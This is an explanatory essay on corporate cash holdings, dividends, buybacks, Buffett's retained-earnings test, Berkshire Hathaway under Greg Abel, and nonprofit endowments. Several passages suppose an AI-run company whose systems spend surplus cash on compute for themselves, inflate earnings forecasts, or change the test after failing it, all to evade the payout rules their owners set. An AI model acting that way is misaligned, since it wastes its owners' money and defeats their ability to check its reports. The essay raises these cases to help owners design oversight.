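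Both the return and the change in cash are fractions of the same starting market value, so the weights measure dollars of market value per dollar of cash. Suppose a company worth $100 million adds $5 million of cash. If its shares then return 4.7 percentage points more than they would have without the extra cash, each dollar has added 94 cents. The value varies between companies:

Value of an extra dollar = γ₁ + γ₂(C/M) + γ₃L

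With invented weights of 1.4, −0.8 and −1, an extra dollar of cash is worth 1.4 − 0.16 − 0.3 = $0.94 in a company whose cash is 20% of its market value and whose L is 30%. If cash is 60% of market value, the extra dollar is worth $0.62. Faulkender and Wang found that an extra dollar was worth less in companies with more cash, more debt or easier access to outside money. Debt lowers the value because some of the benefit goes to lenders, who become more likely to be repaid.

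In the study, an extra dollar held by the average company was worth $0.94, which can happen without any waste. *Existing Methods Provide Unreliable Estimates of the Marginal Value of Cash* (Halford, McConnell and colleagues, 2020) works out reasonable limits on what the dollar is worth. If selling new shares costs 8% of the amount raised, a company that needs $1 has to raise $1 ÷ 0.92 = $1.09, so a dollar it already has is worth up to $1.09. A company with no use for the dollar can only pay it out, and if shareholders owe 15% tax on dividends, the dollar is worth $0.85 to them.

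Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2007), in *Corporate governance and the value of cash holdings*, added a measure of governance to the equation. They compared the third of companies with the most takeover defenses with the third with the fewest, and did the same for ownership by large institutional shareholders. An extra dollar of cash was worth $0.42 in the companies with the most takeover defenses and $0.88 in those with the least ownership by large institutions, and roughly twice as much in the better-governed third on each measure.

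If a poorly governed company holds $10 billion in cash, valuing each dollar at $0.42 implies a loss of $5.8 billion, and valuing each at $0.88 implies a loss of $1.2 billion. This calculation probably exaggerates the loss, because it applies the value of the last dollar to all $10 billion, including the first dollars, which pay wages and suppliers. If the value declines steadily from $1 for the first dollar to $0.42 for the last, the average is $0.71 and the loss is $2.9 billion.

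Halford and colleagues followed the same procedure and got a much smaller effect. This is what each set of estimates implies for $10 billion:

| Measure of governance | Estimate | Poorly governed company | Well-governed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover defenses | Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith | $4.2 billion | $16.2 billion |
| Takeover defenses | Halford and colleagues | $8.8 billion | $12.3 billion |
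| Large institutional shareholders | Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith | $8.8 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Large institutional shareholders | Halford and colleagues | $12.2 billion | $13.7 billion |

Investors seem unlikely to pay $16.2 billion for $10 billion in a bank account, however good the managers. A value of $1.62 per dollar of cash implies that a typical well-governed American company would lose about 38% of any new money to the cost of raising it. Halford and colleagues could get close to Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's original results for takeover defenses only by leaving extreme values in the data, although the original study reported limiting those values.

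They also tested the method. A dollar should be worth about the same to a company whether it is gained or lost, but the method gave $1.07 for companies whose cash had increased and $0.15 for those whose cash had decreased. When they used only small changes in cash, which should have carried little other information about the company, the estimate rose above $3. The likely cause is that cash and the share price often rise for the same reason, such as a successful product, and the other terms in the equation don't fully account for this.

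They therefore doubt that the method can reliably compare groups of companies, even if only the direction of the difference matters. If better governance raises the value of a dollar from $0.60 to $0.70, it has probably reduced waste. But an increase from $1.20 to $1.30 suggests that the company has found it harder to raise outside money. *The Marginal Value of Cash*, which instead estimates the value from a model of why companies save, also criticizes existing methods for producing implausibly high or low figures. Investors probably discount cash held by managers they can't remove, since the difference for takeover defenses survived the replication. But the $0.42 figure is too unreliable for calculating how much an actual company has lost.

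### Good reasons to hold cash

One reason to save is that income varies. Suppose the freight company has a one-in-ten chance each year of a shortfall that would force it to sell $5 million of trucks for $3 million. Keeping $5 million in the bank then saves it an average of $0.2 million a year. A company may also hold cash because it has just sold shares to pay for a factory it hasn't built yet, or because it is waiting for a chance to buy other businesses cheaply, as Berkshire Hathaway does.

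Taxes can also make paying out cash expensive. Until 2018, American companies generally owed US tax on foreign subsidiaries' profits when they brought the money home, which led many to leave it abroad. If the extra tax was 20%, a company with $10 billion abroad could pay its shareholders only $8 billion of it. The shareholders might reasonably prefer to wait for a good foreign investment or a lower tax rate.

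Research companies have a stronger reason than most to save. Half-finished research is worse collateral than a truck because a lender can't easily sell it, and a laboratory that dismisses its scientists in a bad year may not get them back. According to an earlier draft by Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith, the industries with the most cash relative to their size in 2003 included drugs, electronic equipment and computers. An AI-run company that develops its own software could have the same reason to hold a large reserve, even if that reserve would look suspicious at a haulage company.

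### Estimating excess cash

Researchers try to separate the cash a company needs from the rest by predicting how much a similar company would hold. The usual predictors include a company's size, its growth opportunities and how much its cash flow varies. *Excess cash* is what the company holds beyond the prediction. Suppose a company has sales of $5 billion and $1 billion in cash. If the prediction is 12% of sales, or $0.6 billion, its excess cash is $0.4 billion.

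Growth opportunities are difficult to account for because researchers usually measure them with a ratio like Tobin's q, which depends on market value. A company with good opportunities needs more cash, but having more cash also changes its market value. To avoid this circularity, Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith first estimated the ratio from other data and then used that estimate to predict cash.

Like overinvestment in Richardson's measure, excess cash is only a departure from what is usual. In Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's draft, 85% of companies with excess cash still had some the next year, and 78% did three years later. Either a manager who hoards money for decades or a permanent need for cash that the equation leaves out would produce this pattern.

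How companies used their excess cash is better evidence of waste than how much they held. Companies with many takeover defenses typically used up more than half of their excess within five years, while those with few defenses mostly kept theirs. Among companies that drew down their excess, those that had started with more later earned a lower return on their assets, but good governance offset this effect. New projects often lower returns temporarily before they become profitable, but that should happen at well-governed companies too. The comparison also doesn't depend on the unreliable share-price method.

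The size of a company's bank balance can be misleading. Ammann, Oesch and Schmid (2011) describe the evidence linking poor governance to large cash holdings as inconclusive, and cite American research in which poorly governed companies held less cash than others. An organization that quickly spends every surplus on itself will never build up a suspiciously large balance, so its owners need to see what it spent the money on.

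### What 25 companies would have held without dividends

Owners can also prevent a surplus from accumulating. In *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity*, DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz (2004) studied the 25 American industrial companies that had paid the most in dividends since 1950 and were still paying them in 2002. They asked how much cash the companies would have held if they had never paid dividends.

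Together the companies had paid $1.6 trillion in dividends, after adjusting for inflation. Without those payments, their cash would have been about $1.8 trillion in 2002 instead of $157 billion, and at the median company it would have been 51% of total assets instead of 6%. With that cash, the companies could have repaid all their long-term debt and still had more than $1 trillion left.

The estimate leaves out earlier dividends, including $48.5 billion that General Motors paid before 1950, and assumes that the retained money would have earned nothing after tax and inflation. If it had earned 1% a year, the companies would have had about $2 trillion more cash. But the estimate also assumes that they would have run their businesses the same way, and managers with that much money would almost certainly have spent some of it. The $1.8 trillion therefore measures how much spending power the dividends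 took away from managers, but not how much the managers would have wasted.

The published version of the research, *Dividend policy and the earned/contributed capital mix* (DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz, 2006), places more emphasis on a company's stage of life. Young companies depend on money from investors and rarely pay dividends, while mature ones depend mostly on profits they have kept and usually do pay them. In the 2004 version, a company of median size on the New York Stock Exchange had about a 50% chance of paying dividends if a tenth of its shareholders' equity came from retained profits, and more than an 80% chance if nine-tenths did. Shareholders may demand dividends from mature companies because they fear waste, but the pattern would also appear if loyal managers paid them after running out of good projects.

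Whatever the managers' reasons, a dividend removes money they could otherwise misuse. A company that pays one regularly also implicitly promises to continue, and everyone can see if it stops. Once a company has paid out its surplus, it must go back to investors, and face their scrutiny, when it wants to expand. As the oil companies' experience showed, debt makes the promise enforceable in court, but it is also more dangerous in a bad year.

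### Dividends and buybacks

In a buyback, a company pays cash for some of its own shares, and the shareholders who don't sell own a larger part of what remains. American shareholders have often paid less tax on buybacks than on dividends. Between 1972 and 2017, the top tax rate for individuals ranged from 15% to 70% on dividends and from 15% to 28% on gains from buybacks. This difference may partly explain why Faulkender and Wang found that an extra dollar of cash was worth less in companies that favored dividends over buybacks.

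Dividends and buybacks both remove surplus cash, but buybacks usually involve a weaker promise, because a company can buy back fewer shares next year without announcing a cut. DeAngelo and colleagues therefore argue that regular dividends are the better check on companies that keep producing surplus cash. They also doubt that the 25 companies could have made all their payouts through buybacks. If buybacks had been taxed 10 percentage points less than dividends, the government would have lost about $160 billion in revenue and would probably have stopped them.

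The effect of a buyback on the remaining shareholders also depends on the price paid. Suppose a company has 10 million shares worth $10 each and buys back 1.6 million of them at $12.50, for $20 million. The remaining 8.4 million shares are worth $80 million in total, or $9.52 each. The sellers gained $4 million at the expense of the remaining shareholders. Dividends avoid this problem because every share receives the same amount.

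A payout can also serve the people who decide on it. The lawsuit winners used buybacks to remove large shareholders, and at the two companies that paid out much of their awards as dividends, managers and founding families owned many of the shares. Bonuses can distort the decision too. A company with $10 million in earnings and 10 million shares earns $1.00 per share. If it buys back 5% of the shares, earnings per share rise to about $1.05, ignoring the interest it loses on the cash. A manager whose bonus depends on reaching $1.04 might choose the buyback over a good research project.

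### Whether payouts starve investment

Critics of buybacks argue that companies should spend the money on equipment, research and wages instead. DeAngelo's review of payout research, *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025), discusses how buybacks have become a political issue in recent years. It also points out that mature companies, which have reached the stage of distributing cash, dominate the stock market by value. We should therefore expect large total payouts, which don't by themselves show that companies are neglecting good projects. Shareholders can also invest the money they receive in companies that need it.

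Chang, Opie and colleagues tracked what companies did with their cash over three decades in *The Evolution of Corporate Uses of Cash Flow*. Companies put much less of it into working capital, such as unsold goods and customers' unpaid bills, and used much more to reduce their funding from shareholders. But the link between cash flow and investment did not weaken, which suggests that the extra payouts mostly replaced spending on working capital, not on new equipment. An average for all companies can still hide some that gave up good projects to buy back shares.

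The objection is strongest where outside money is expensive. In one version of the freight example, the $6 million of compute has a net present value of $0.5 million. If the company has paid out its cash and raising more costs 8%, it has to raise $6.52 million to buy the compute, and the $0.52 million in financing costs exceeds the project's value. The company gives up the compute, and its owners lose the $0.5 million it would have added. In the original version, the compute loses $1 million, and investors who understand the forecast will refuse to pay for it. If the owners can't tell which version they face, paying out the cash is better on average whenever the chance that the compute is a bad investment exceeds one in three.

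The form of the payout rule also matters, especially if AI systems make the spending decisions. Suppose the owners tell the freight company to pay out whatever cash is left at the end of the year. The systems can spend all $10 million first and pay out nothing. A fixed payout of $6 million at the start of the year leaves enough for the $4 million of good trucks. But if only $8 million comes in, the company can afford only half of them.

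A payout of 60% of incoming cash, due before the systems make any investment, would leave $3.2 million in that poorer year. To buy the rest of the trucks, the systems would have to ask the owners for $0.8 million and show them the forecast. The owners would have to calculate incoming cash before any spending on rented compute, or the systems could reduce the payout by renting more. American law sets a minimum payout for many charitable foundations for a similar purpose.

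## Berkshire Hathaway's test: does each retained dollar create a dollar of value?

Owners who set a payout rule still have to decide when a company should keep its earnings. Warren Buffett, who ran the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway for 60 years, proposed that a company keep a dollar of earnings only if doing so creates at least a dollar of market value for its owners. Berkshire applies this test to itself and has not paid a dividend since 1967.

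### The rule and the arithmetic behind it

In *Warren Buffett's 1983 Shareholder Letter*, Buffett promised to check "on a five-year rolling basis" whether each retained dollar had delivered at least $1 of market value. He gave his reasons in *Warren Buffett's 1984 Shareholder Letter*. Managers like to keep earnings because it lets them expand their empires and operate in comfort, but he thought they should do so only if there was a reasonable prospect, preferably backed by the company's record, of creating a dollar of value for each dollar kept.

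Buffett exempted from the test what he called restricted earnings, the part of reported profit that a company has to reinvest just to maintain its position. If a trucking company has set aside $100,000 to replace a truck and inflation has raised the price to $130,000, then $30,000 of its reported profit has to go toward the truck and isn't available to the owners.

The rest of the rule follows from the cost of capital, k. If a retained dollar earns r a year forever, its value today is

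r ÷ (1 + k) + r ÷ (1 + k)² + r ÷ (1 + k)³ + … = r ÷ k

A retained dollar is worth r/k dollars, which is at least $1 whenever r is at least k. With k at 8%, a dollar invested at 10% is worth $1.25 and a dollar invested at 4% is worth 50 cents. The net present value of retaining the dollar is r/k − 1, so Buffett's rule is the ordinary net present value rule applied to retained earnings.

Buffett illustrated the test with a bond that pays 10% forever and lets its owner take the interest either in cash or in more of the same bonds. If other bonds pay 5%, each dollar of interest taken in bonds is worth $2, so even an owner who needs cash should take the bonds and sell them. If other bonds pay 15%, each dollar taken in bonds is worth 67 cents, so everyone should take the cash. A company's shareholders face the same choice, except that they have to guess r and the managers usually choose for them.

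### When the whole market moves

Suppose a listed railway is worth $50 billion and retains $10 billion over five years. Its cost of capital is 8%, and it invests the money at 10%, which adds $1 billion to its yearly earnings. Those extra earnings are worth $12.5 billion, so the railway should end the period worth $62.5 billion, a gain of $1.25 per retained dollar.

But if share prices across the market fall by 20% relative to earnings, the railway ends up worth $50 billion and appears to have created nothing. A badly run railway that earns 4% on what it invests can pass the test if the market rises.

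| Share prices relative to earnings, whole market | Gain per retained dollar if r = 10% | Gain per retained dollar if r = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall by 20% | $0.00 | −$0.60 |
| No change | $1.25 | $0.50 |
| Rise by 20% | $2.50 | $1.60 |

To correct for this, divide the final market value by the change in the market's price-earnings ratio (share prices divided by earnings per share):

Value per retained dollar = [final value ÷ (1 + g) − starting value] ÷ earnings retained

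Here g is the change in that ratio. The badly run railway in the rising market ends up worth $66 billion, so the correction gives 66 ÷ 1.2 − 50 = $5 billion, or 50 cents per dollar, which is the right answer.

Using the change in a share index for g would be a mistake, because an index also rises when its companies reinvest their profits. Dividing by the whole rise would penalize a railway for other companies' good investments. Even the price-earnings ratio is imperfect, since it can change for one industry and not for others.

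### Buffett's amendment

Berkshire failed the original test over 1971–75, long before Buffett wrote it down. According to the yearly figures in Berkshire Hathaway's *Warren Buffett's 2025 Shareholder Letter* (which his successor, Greg Abel, wrote), its shares rose by 80.5% in 1971 and fell by 48.7% in 1974. They ended 1975 almost exactly where they had started 1971, so five years of retained earnings had added almost nothing to the share price. In 1976 the shares rose by 129.3%, and the gain over 1972–76 was 27%.

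Buffett admitted the problem in early 2010, after a question at the 2009 annual meeting. The Rational Walk's *Buffett Clarifies Retained Earnings Policy* (2010) reproduces his amendment. He explained that after a sharp fall in the market, investors may pay a smaller premium over Berkshire's *book value*, the owners' equity recorded in its accounts. He replaced the five-year test with two conditions:

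- Berkshire's book value grew by more than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned over the period.
- Its shares consistently sold for more than book value.

These conditions are less sensitive to a market fall, but they test less directly what happened to the retained money. A company that pays no dividends increases its book value by roughly what it earns, so the first condition compares its overall profitability with the return on shares. A company that pays out most of its earnings could fail this condition however well it invested, because its book value would hardly grow.

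A company can meet the second condition even if it invests badly. Suppose a company with a book value of $100 billion and a market value of $200 billion retains $10 billion and spends it on projects worth $5 billion. Its book value rises to $110 billion and its market value to $205 billion. The shares still sell for 1.86 times book value, although each retained dollar added only 50 cents of market value. The Rational Walk makes the same objection, and adds that shareholders should be skeptical when a manager changes a test that the company has recently failed.

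The blog nevertheless acknowledges the merit in Buffett's reason for the change. A strict reading of the old rule would have forced Berkshire to pay a dividend in early 2009, just when it could buy other companies' shares cheaply. That is a good argument against applying the original test mechanically, but correcting for the market's price-earnings ratio would have solved much of the problem while keeping the focus on retained earnings.

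### What large companies earned on retained money

In 1970, William Baumol, Peggy Heim, Burton Malkiel and Richard Quandt tried to estimate r for large companies. They related the growth in companies' earnings to the money invested earlier, and estimated separate returns for reinvested cash, new debt and new shares. Reinvested cash earned 3.0–4.6% a year. New debt and new shares earned significantly more, and shareholders could have earned 13–18% on the stock market over the same period.

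At those rates, r/k is between 3.0 ÷ 18 and 4.6 ÷ 13, so a retained dollar was worth about 17 to 35 cents. The market return may overstate what shareholders required, since it came from a good period for shares. But even if they required only 8%, a retained dollar would have been worth at most 58 cents. This fits Jensen's later argument that managers spend money less carefully when they don't have to ask investors for it.

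Irwin Friend and Frank Husic disputed the statistical methods behind the estimates in 1973, and there are simpler reasons for caution. Companies tend to sell new shares when they have an unusually good project, so the return on that money is a poor guide to what they could have earned on retained cash. Investments also take different amounts of time to pay off, and a research program may add nothing to earnings within the period studied.

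Replacement spending can also make the return on reinvested cash look too low. Suppose a company reinvests $10 million, half to replace worn-out trucks and half to expand at a 10% return. Earnings rise by $0.5 million, or 5% of the $10 million reinvested. The replacement trucks may have been an excellent investment, because earnings would have fallen without them, but they do not add to growth. Money from new shares more often pays for expansion, so this error affects its measured return less.

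Baumol and colleagues replied that the low returns were concentrated in companies that issued little or no new equity. Jensen's account explains that pattern better than a general error in measuring reinvested cash would. Later research on 699 large corporations from 1970 to 1988 also found low returns on investment. The evidence gives owners reason to be suspicious of retained earnings in general, but the 3.0–4.6% figure probably understates what the money earned.

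### Berkshire under its new chief executive

Greg Abel became Berkshire's chief executive in January 2026. *Berkshire Hathaway’s Abel Vows Firm Will Thrive Beyond Buffett* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that under him the company will pay no dividend as long as each retained dollar is "reasonably likely" to create more than a dollar of market value. This is a forecast by the people who would keep the money, so the past record is still worth checking.

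edgar.tools' *BERKSHIRE HATHAWAY INC* gives the retained earnings in Berkshire's accounts, and later company and press reports bring them up to September 2026. Accountants record buybacks separately, so we have to subtract them.

- Increase in retained earnings, 2022–25: $763.2 billion − $534.4 billion = $228.8 billion
- Net earnings, January–September 2026: $57.9 billion
- Buybacks since the end of 2021: −$33.5 billion
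- Money actually retained: about $253 billion

By early November, Berkshire was worth $1.21 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Berkshire ramps up buybacks under new CEO Greg Abel* (2026). Its share price had risen by a little over 90% since the end of 2021, so the same shares were worth about $630 billion then. The gain of about $580 billion is roughly $2.30 per retained dollar.

Berkshire would still pass after the correction unless the market's price-earnings ratio had risen by more than about 37%, which is unlikely because shares were already expensive at the end of 2021. The calculation is rough because Berkshire's net earnings include changes in the value of the shares it owns, so a rising market increases both its earnings and its market value.

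Berkshire does less well on Buffett's amended test. Its shares sell for well above book value, but its book value rose by only about 42% from the end of 2021 to the end of 2025. That is about 9% a year, close to the long-run return on American shares, so whether Berkshire meets the first condition could depend on the years chosen.

The test is unreliable over a period as short as Abel's tenure so far, because the share price can change much faster than his investments can improve. NDTV Profit's *Berkshire Hathaway Boosts Buybacks As Operating Income Slips* (2026) reports that the shares fell by about 1% in the first nine months of the year, then rose by nearly 15% in about five weeks while the S&P 500 fell by nearly 4%. Berkshire had retained about $43 billion in those nine months. That money appeared to have destroyed value at the end of September, but to have created more than $3 per dollar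 by early November.

Berkshire held $377.4 billion in cash and Treasury bills at the end of September, or about $357 billion after subtracting bills it had bought but not yet paid for. Each of those dollars is worth about a dollar, before tax and any discount for how managers might use it. The owners' alternative at the same risk is also a Treasury bill, so the return r and the cost of capital k are both about 4%. Using an 8% cost of capital would wrongly value each dollar at about 50 cents.

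As Abel words the test, however, each dollar kept as cash must create more than a dollar of value, so the case for keeping it depends on what it will eventually buy. In his letter, he calls the cash "dry powder" and adds that Berkshire needs some of it to support its insurance business.

Owners can estimate the cost of waiting. If Treasury bills return 4% a year and shares normally return 8%, $100 billion grows to $122 billion in bills over five years and $147 billion in shares. Holding bills pays off only if share prices end up at least 17% lower than they would have been after five normal years. Bill Stone, an investment manager quoted in Financial Express' *Why is Berkshire spending $9.6 billion buying its own shares* (2026), expects Berkshire to buy "pieces of companies" if the boom in AI infrastructure collapses. Such purchases could justify the wait, but nobody can test that unless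 the collapse happens.

Abel has begun to spend more. Berkshire bought back $9.6 billion of its shares in the third quarter and about $2 billion more in October, after buying back none in 2025. It also paid $6.8 billion for the homebuilder Taylor Morrison. But Abel will buy back shares only when he thinks they are worth more than their price. The recent rise in the share price has probably stopped the purchases, according to Boston 25 News' *Berkshire Hathaway buys back $9.6 billion of its own stock* (2026). So the price rise that improves Berkshire's score on the retained-dollar test also leaves more cash in the company.

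### A good business can hide bad projects

Even a correct market value gives only the average result for all the money retained. Suppose a company retains $10 billion, investing $2 billion in its main business at a 40% return and spending the other $8 billion on acquisitions that earn 4%. With a cost of capital of 8%, the investment in the main business is worth $10 billion and the acquisitions are worth $4 billion. The company has created $1.40 of value per retained dollar and passes the test easily, but its owners would have had $18 billion instead of $14 billion if it had paid out the $8 billion.

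Buffett thought that one strong business often hides a company's poor investments elsewhere, just as one professional can give a golf team a respectable score despite several hopeless amateurs. He also noticed that chief executives apply the right test to their subsidiaries. They make a division that earns 5% send its cash to one that earns 15%, and demand a full explanation if it wants to keep the money, but they seldom give their own shareholders the same explanation for the whole company.

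Owners should therefore test each large use of retained money separately. In an AI-run company, they would estimate one return for the compute its systems bought for themselves and another for trucks or warehouses. The systems might reply that the compute is a restricted expense, needed just to keep up with rivals. That could be true, but the owners should ask for evidence that the company would lose customers without the compute.

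Buffett had a personal reason to apply the test honestly, because he and his partner Charlie Munger held 47% of Berkshire's shares in 1984. AI systems that own no shares don't have that reason, so their owners would be unwise to let them set the test or change it after a bad result.

### Valuing a company with no share price

A private company has no market value to compare with its retained earnings, so its owners need a valuation from someone independent of the managers. Suppose the freight company earns $4.8 million a year, retains $30 million over five years, and then earns $6.72 million a year. At an 8% cost of capital, its value has risen from $60 million to $84 million. That $24 million gain is 80 cents per retained dollar, so the company fails the test.

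If the valuer uses a rate of 8% at the start but 7% at the end, the final value is $96 million. The gain becomes $36 million, or $1.20 per dollar, and the company passes the test even though it earned no more. The owners should keep the rate fixed when they judge past decisions, and use the current rate only to decide whether to retain more money now.

The forecast of earnings matters just as much. If the company's AI systems predict that last year's compute will add another $1 million a year, the valuation rises by $12.5 million, which is again enough to turn a fail into a pass. The valuer can reduce this risk by counting only savings that have already appeared in the fuel and wage bills. That may undervalue investments that take longer to pay off, so the owners could repeat the valuation a few years later. An offer from an outside buyer would be better evidence of the company's value if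 the buyer has checked the forecast independently.

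## University and charity endowments: surplus without owners

The owners of a private company have no stock price to consult, but they can demand a dividend or sell the business. A nonprofit has no owners. The law forbids it to distribute profits to the people who control it, so it issues no shares, and no raider can buy control. Beneficiaries such as students and patients rarely vote on how it is run. An AI-run organization without effective owners would have the same gaps in supervision.

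Donors partly take the place of owners, since large ones often sit on the board. But they can't get their money back if the organization saves too much of it, and they may not want to give to a rival. Hansmann (1990) points out in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* that a Harvard graduate who thinks Harvard saves too much is unlikely to give to Yale instead. Telling Harvard to spend a gift at once doesn't help much either, because Harvard can save some of its other income instead.

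### Why universities hold endowments at all

An *endowment* is a fund that an organization invests and draws on to pay some of its costs. In 1988, Harvard's was worth $4.2 billion and Yale's $2.1 billion. When a university adds money to its endowment, it has less to spend on today's students and research. Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, believed that universities had given surprisingly little thought to why they saved so much, and he examined the possible reasons.

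The usual reason for saving was fairness between generations. James Tobin, the economist behind Tobin's q, described trustees as "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present." Hansmann doubted that fairness requires saving. If the economy keeps growing, future students will be richer than today's, so saving for them transfers money from poorer people to richer ones.

A better argument for saving is based on returns. Over the previous sixty years, endowments had earned about 4% a year after inflation, while income per person had grown by about 2% a year. At those rates, $1,000 saved for fifty years becomes about $7,100, and incomes become 2.7 times as high. If an extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income, the money would do about 2.6 times as much good in fifty years as it would today. But the same arithmetic favors waiting a hundred years over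 waiting fifty, so it can't be used to decide when a university should spend. It also leaves out the benefits that research and teaching funded now would produce over the following decades.

Insurance is a more convincing reason. A university can't sell shares in a bad year, and its buildings make poor collateral. It also can't easily dismiss tenured professors or send students home halfway through a degree. By Hansmann's estimate, Yale's endowment in 1986 could have replaced all of its federal funding, about a quarter of its budget, for twenty years. However, Yale's spending rule did not fit this purpose:

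Spending this year = 0.7 × last year's spending + 0.3 × 4.5% × current value of the endowment

Suppose a university's endowment has been worth $2 billion for years, so the spending rule pays out $90 million a year. If the endowment loses a fifth of its value and does not recover, the rule cuts spending to $84.6 million in the first year and eventually to $72 million. If the endowment served as insurance, the university would draw on it to maintain the budget, but under this rule it cuts the budget to preserve the endowment.

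Yale also does not appear to have used its endowment as insurance. Its budget stopped growing in the 1970s and energy costs soared, but its withdrawals minus new gifts averaged only 2.2% of the endowment a year from 1971 to 1980. These net withdrawals exceeded 4.5% in only one of the 66 years to 1985. The 1970s are hard to interpret, though, because share prices also fell, and the trustees may not have wanted to sell at low prices.

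Endowments can also protect a university's independence. Harvard received 55% of its income from the Massachusetts legislature in the eighteenth century, and legislators expected a say in its religious teaching. After the public money ended, Harvard built an endowment from private gifts. It became independent of the legislature, but Boston's business elite came to dominate its administration.

Lawrence Solum, a legal scholar quoted in Crooked Timber's *Private University Endowments* (2008), defends large endowments because universities produce ideas that intellectual property law can't protect, and he thinks society benefits when they can do so without answering to markets or elections. The same freedom makes it easier to waste money, and Hansmann cites Adam Smith's complaint that endowments encourage irrelevance and sloth. Hansmann also noticed that Yale's endowment shrank relative to its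 budget as government funding grew after the Second World War, although a university worried about political pressure should have saved more during that period.

Hansmann then offered some less flattering reasons as possibilities. A large reserve makes the jobs of administrators and professors safer, though he noted that many professors would rather spend more now. Trustees often come from business and understand investments better than research, so they may treat the size of the endowment as the measure of success.

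The most suggestive evidence comes from private foundations, which usually make grants from one founder's gift. Few founders of large American foundations required them to preserve the original sum, but most of these foundations have preserved it anyway. They can't be doing this to please donors, because they expect no further gifts.

### Promises to donors and staff

Donors to a university's endowment may require it to keep a gift forever and spend only the income. Courts enforce these conditions on charitable gifts, although they reject most permanent restrictions on property. Tait (2025), in *Revisiting Henry Hansmann*, describes all endowment funds as restricted in this way. But by Hansmann's figures, 34% of the average university's endowment in 1985 had no such donor restriction, and the university had chosen to treat that money as permanent.

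Donor restrictions can make a large endowment more reasonable. If a university has $1 billion but can use only $340 million in an emergency, it may need a larger total than an organization that can spend everything. Restrictions can also keep money tied to a purpose that no longer matters much, and after the donor dies, nobody can ask him whether he would change the terms.

Some costs also have no end date. If a university promises to fund a professorship forever at $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, it needs $5 million invested at 4% above inflation ($200,000 ÷ 0.04). A hundred such professorships need $500 million. An outsider might see that sum as 25 years of unspent salaries, although the university has already promised all of the income.

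Hoxby (2012), in *Endowment Management Based on a Positive Model of the University*, offers a more general defense of endowments. In her model, universities hold endowments and subsidize tuition to contribute as much as possible to society's knowledge. The model shows that a loyal university could have good reason to save, but not that any particular endowment is the right size.

### Estimating an excess endowment

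Core, Guay and Verdi (2006), in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, tried to identify nonprofits that had saved more than they needed. They used tax filings from 8,727 American organizations between 1992 and 2001, mostly in health and education. They counted cash, savings and securities as the endowment, measured it in years of spending, and estimated what would be normal:

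Endowment ÷ yearly spending = β₀ + β₁Volatility + β₂Size + β₃Debt + β₄(Debt × Volatility) + state effect + industry effect + ε

Volatility is how much the organization's revenue varied over five years, relative to its average. Size is the logarithm of revenue, and Debt is 1 if the organization has borrowed in the past ten years and 0 otherwise. Organizations with unsteady revenue held more, while large ones and those that could borrow held less. The excess is the residual, ε, as in Richardson's measure of overinvestment. If a charity spends $10 million a year and has $25 million saved, its ratio is 2.5. If the equation predicts 1, its excess endowment is one and a half years of spending, or $15 million.

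The equation follows Raymond Fisman and Glenn Hubbard's 2002 model, in which donors weigh the safety an endowment provides against the risk that managers will misuse it. Donors should therefore accept larger endowments where supervision is good. Fisman and Hubbard measured supervision with an index of how closely each state regulates nonprofits. If their reasoning is right, a large endowment may mean that donors have good reason to trust the managers.

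Core and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each state instead of using the index. This accounts for differences in regulation between states, but it hides any excess common to a state, just as Richardson's industry effects hide waste common to an industry.

They considered three reasons for an excess endowment and compared the quarter of organizations with the largest excess with the rest.

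| Reason for the excess | What should follow | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The organization is saving for growth | It soon spends the money on programs or buildings | 62% of organizations that entered the top quarter were still there five years later |
| Supervision is unusually good | At least the usual share of spending goes to programs | Programs' share of spending was 1.8 percentage points lower |
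| Managers are serving themselves | Less goes to programs and more to managers | Chief executives earned about 8% more |

An earlier study found that only 39% of the companies with the most excess cash were still in the top quarter after five years. Nonprofits whose excess lasted showed no significant growth in programs or buildings over two years. Core and colleagues concluded that agency problems best explained the pattern, but most managers left the money invested, so they do not seem to have been building empires.

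The difference in program spending is small, and it may have an innocent cause. Suppose a charity spends $10 million a year, 81% of it on programs, and then adds $30 million to its endowment. If an investment manager charges 0.5% a year and the charity records this as administration, its administrative costs rise by $150,000. The share of spending that goes to programs falls by about 1.2 percentage points, although the charity spends as much on them as before. A larger fund may also make the chief executive's job more demanding, which could justify some of the extra pay.

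Organizations whose excess endowment soon disappeared increased their programs and buildings, as expected if they had been saving for growth. But they too spent a smaller share on programs and paid their executives more. This weakens the case against the managers, because low program spending and high executive pay don't reliably separate those who hoard money from those who are about to use it well.

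Donor restrictions do not seem to explain the results. Core and colleagues repeated the tests for 1998–2001 using only unrestricted assets, and the links with program spending and pay appeared stronger. The finding on growth is less certain. In *A Replication of "Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms"*, Calabrese and Gupta (2019) confirmed that excess endowments had no link with growth in program spending, but found that those that persisted were associated with growth in fixed assets such as buildings. The buildings may have served the beneficiaries or given the staff nicer offices.

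### What universities do after losses

A sudden loss shows more clearly what managers want to protect. Most universities say they pay out a fixed percentage, often 5%, of the endowment's average value over the past three years. If the endowment was worth $80 million, $90 million and $100 million in those years, the payout is 5% of the $90 million average, or $4.5 million. A market crash during the current year should not change that year's payout, because the rule uses only past values.

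Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014), in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, found that universities often broke their own payout rules after a loss and paid out less, but followed the rules after a gain. An earlier version, Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2010), covers about 200 doctoral universities from 1987 to 2009. It compares each university with others of the same type, public or private, in the same state and year, so a regional recession can't easily explain the difference.

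The cuts affected teaching and research. Compared with universities that had smaller losses, a university that lost the equivalent of 10% of its budget had 2.9% fewer tenured and tenure-track professors that year, and lost a further 6.1% the next year. Universities also cut secretaries and maintenance workers, but the researchers found no effect on the number of administrators.

Losses led to these lower payouts only where the endowment was within 10% of what it had been worth when the president took office. This pattern fits a president who wants to leave behind a larger endowment than he inherited, since he would be most reluctant to spend when the total is close to its starting value. There is little apparent reason for prudence to depend on when he took office. More than three-quarters of endowments had the president or the chief financial officer on the investment committee, so presidents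 could probably influence the payout.

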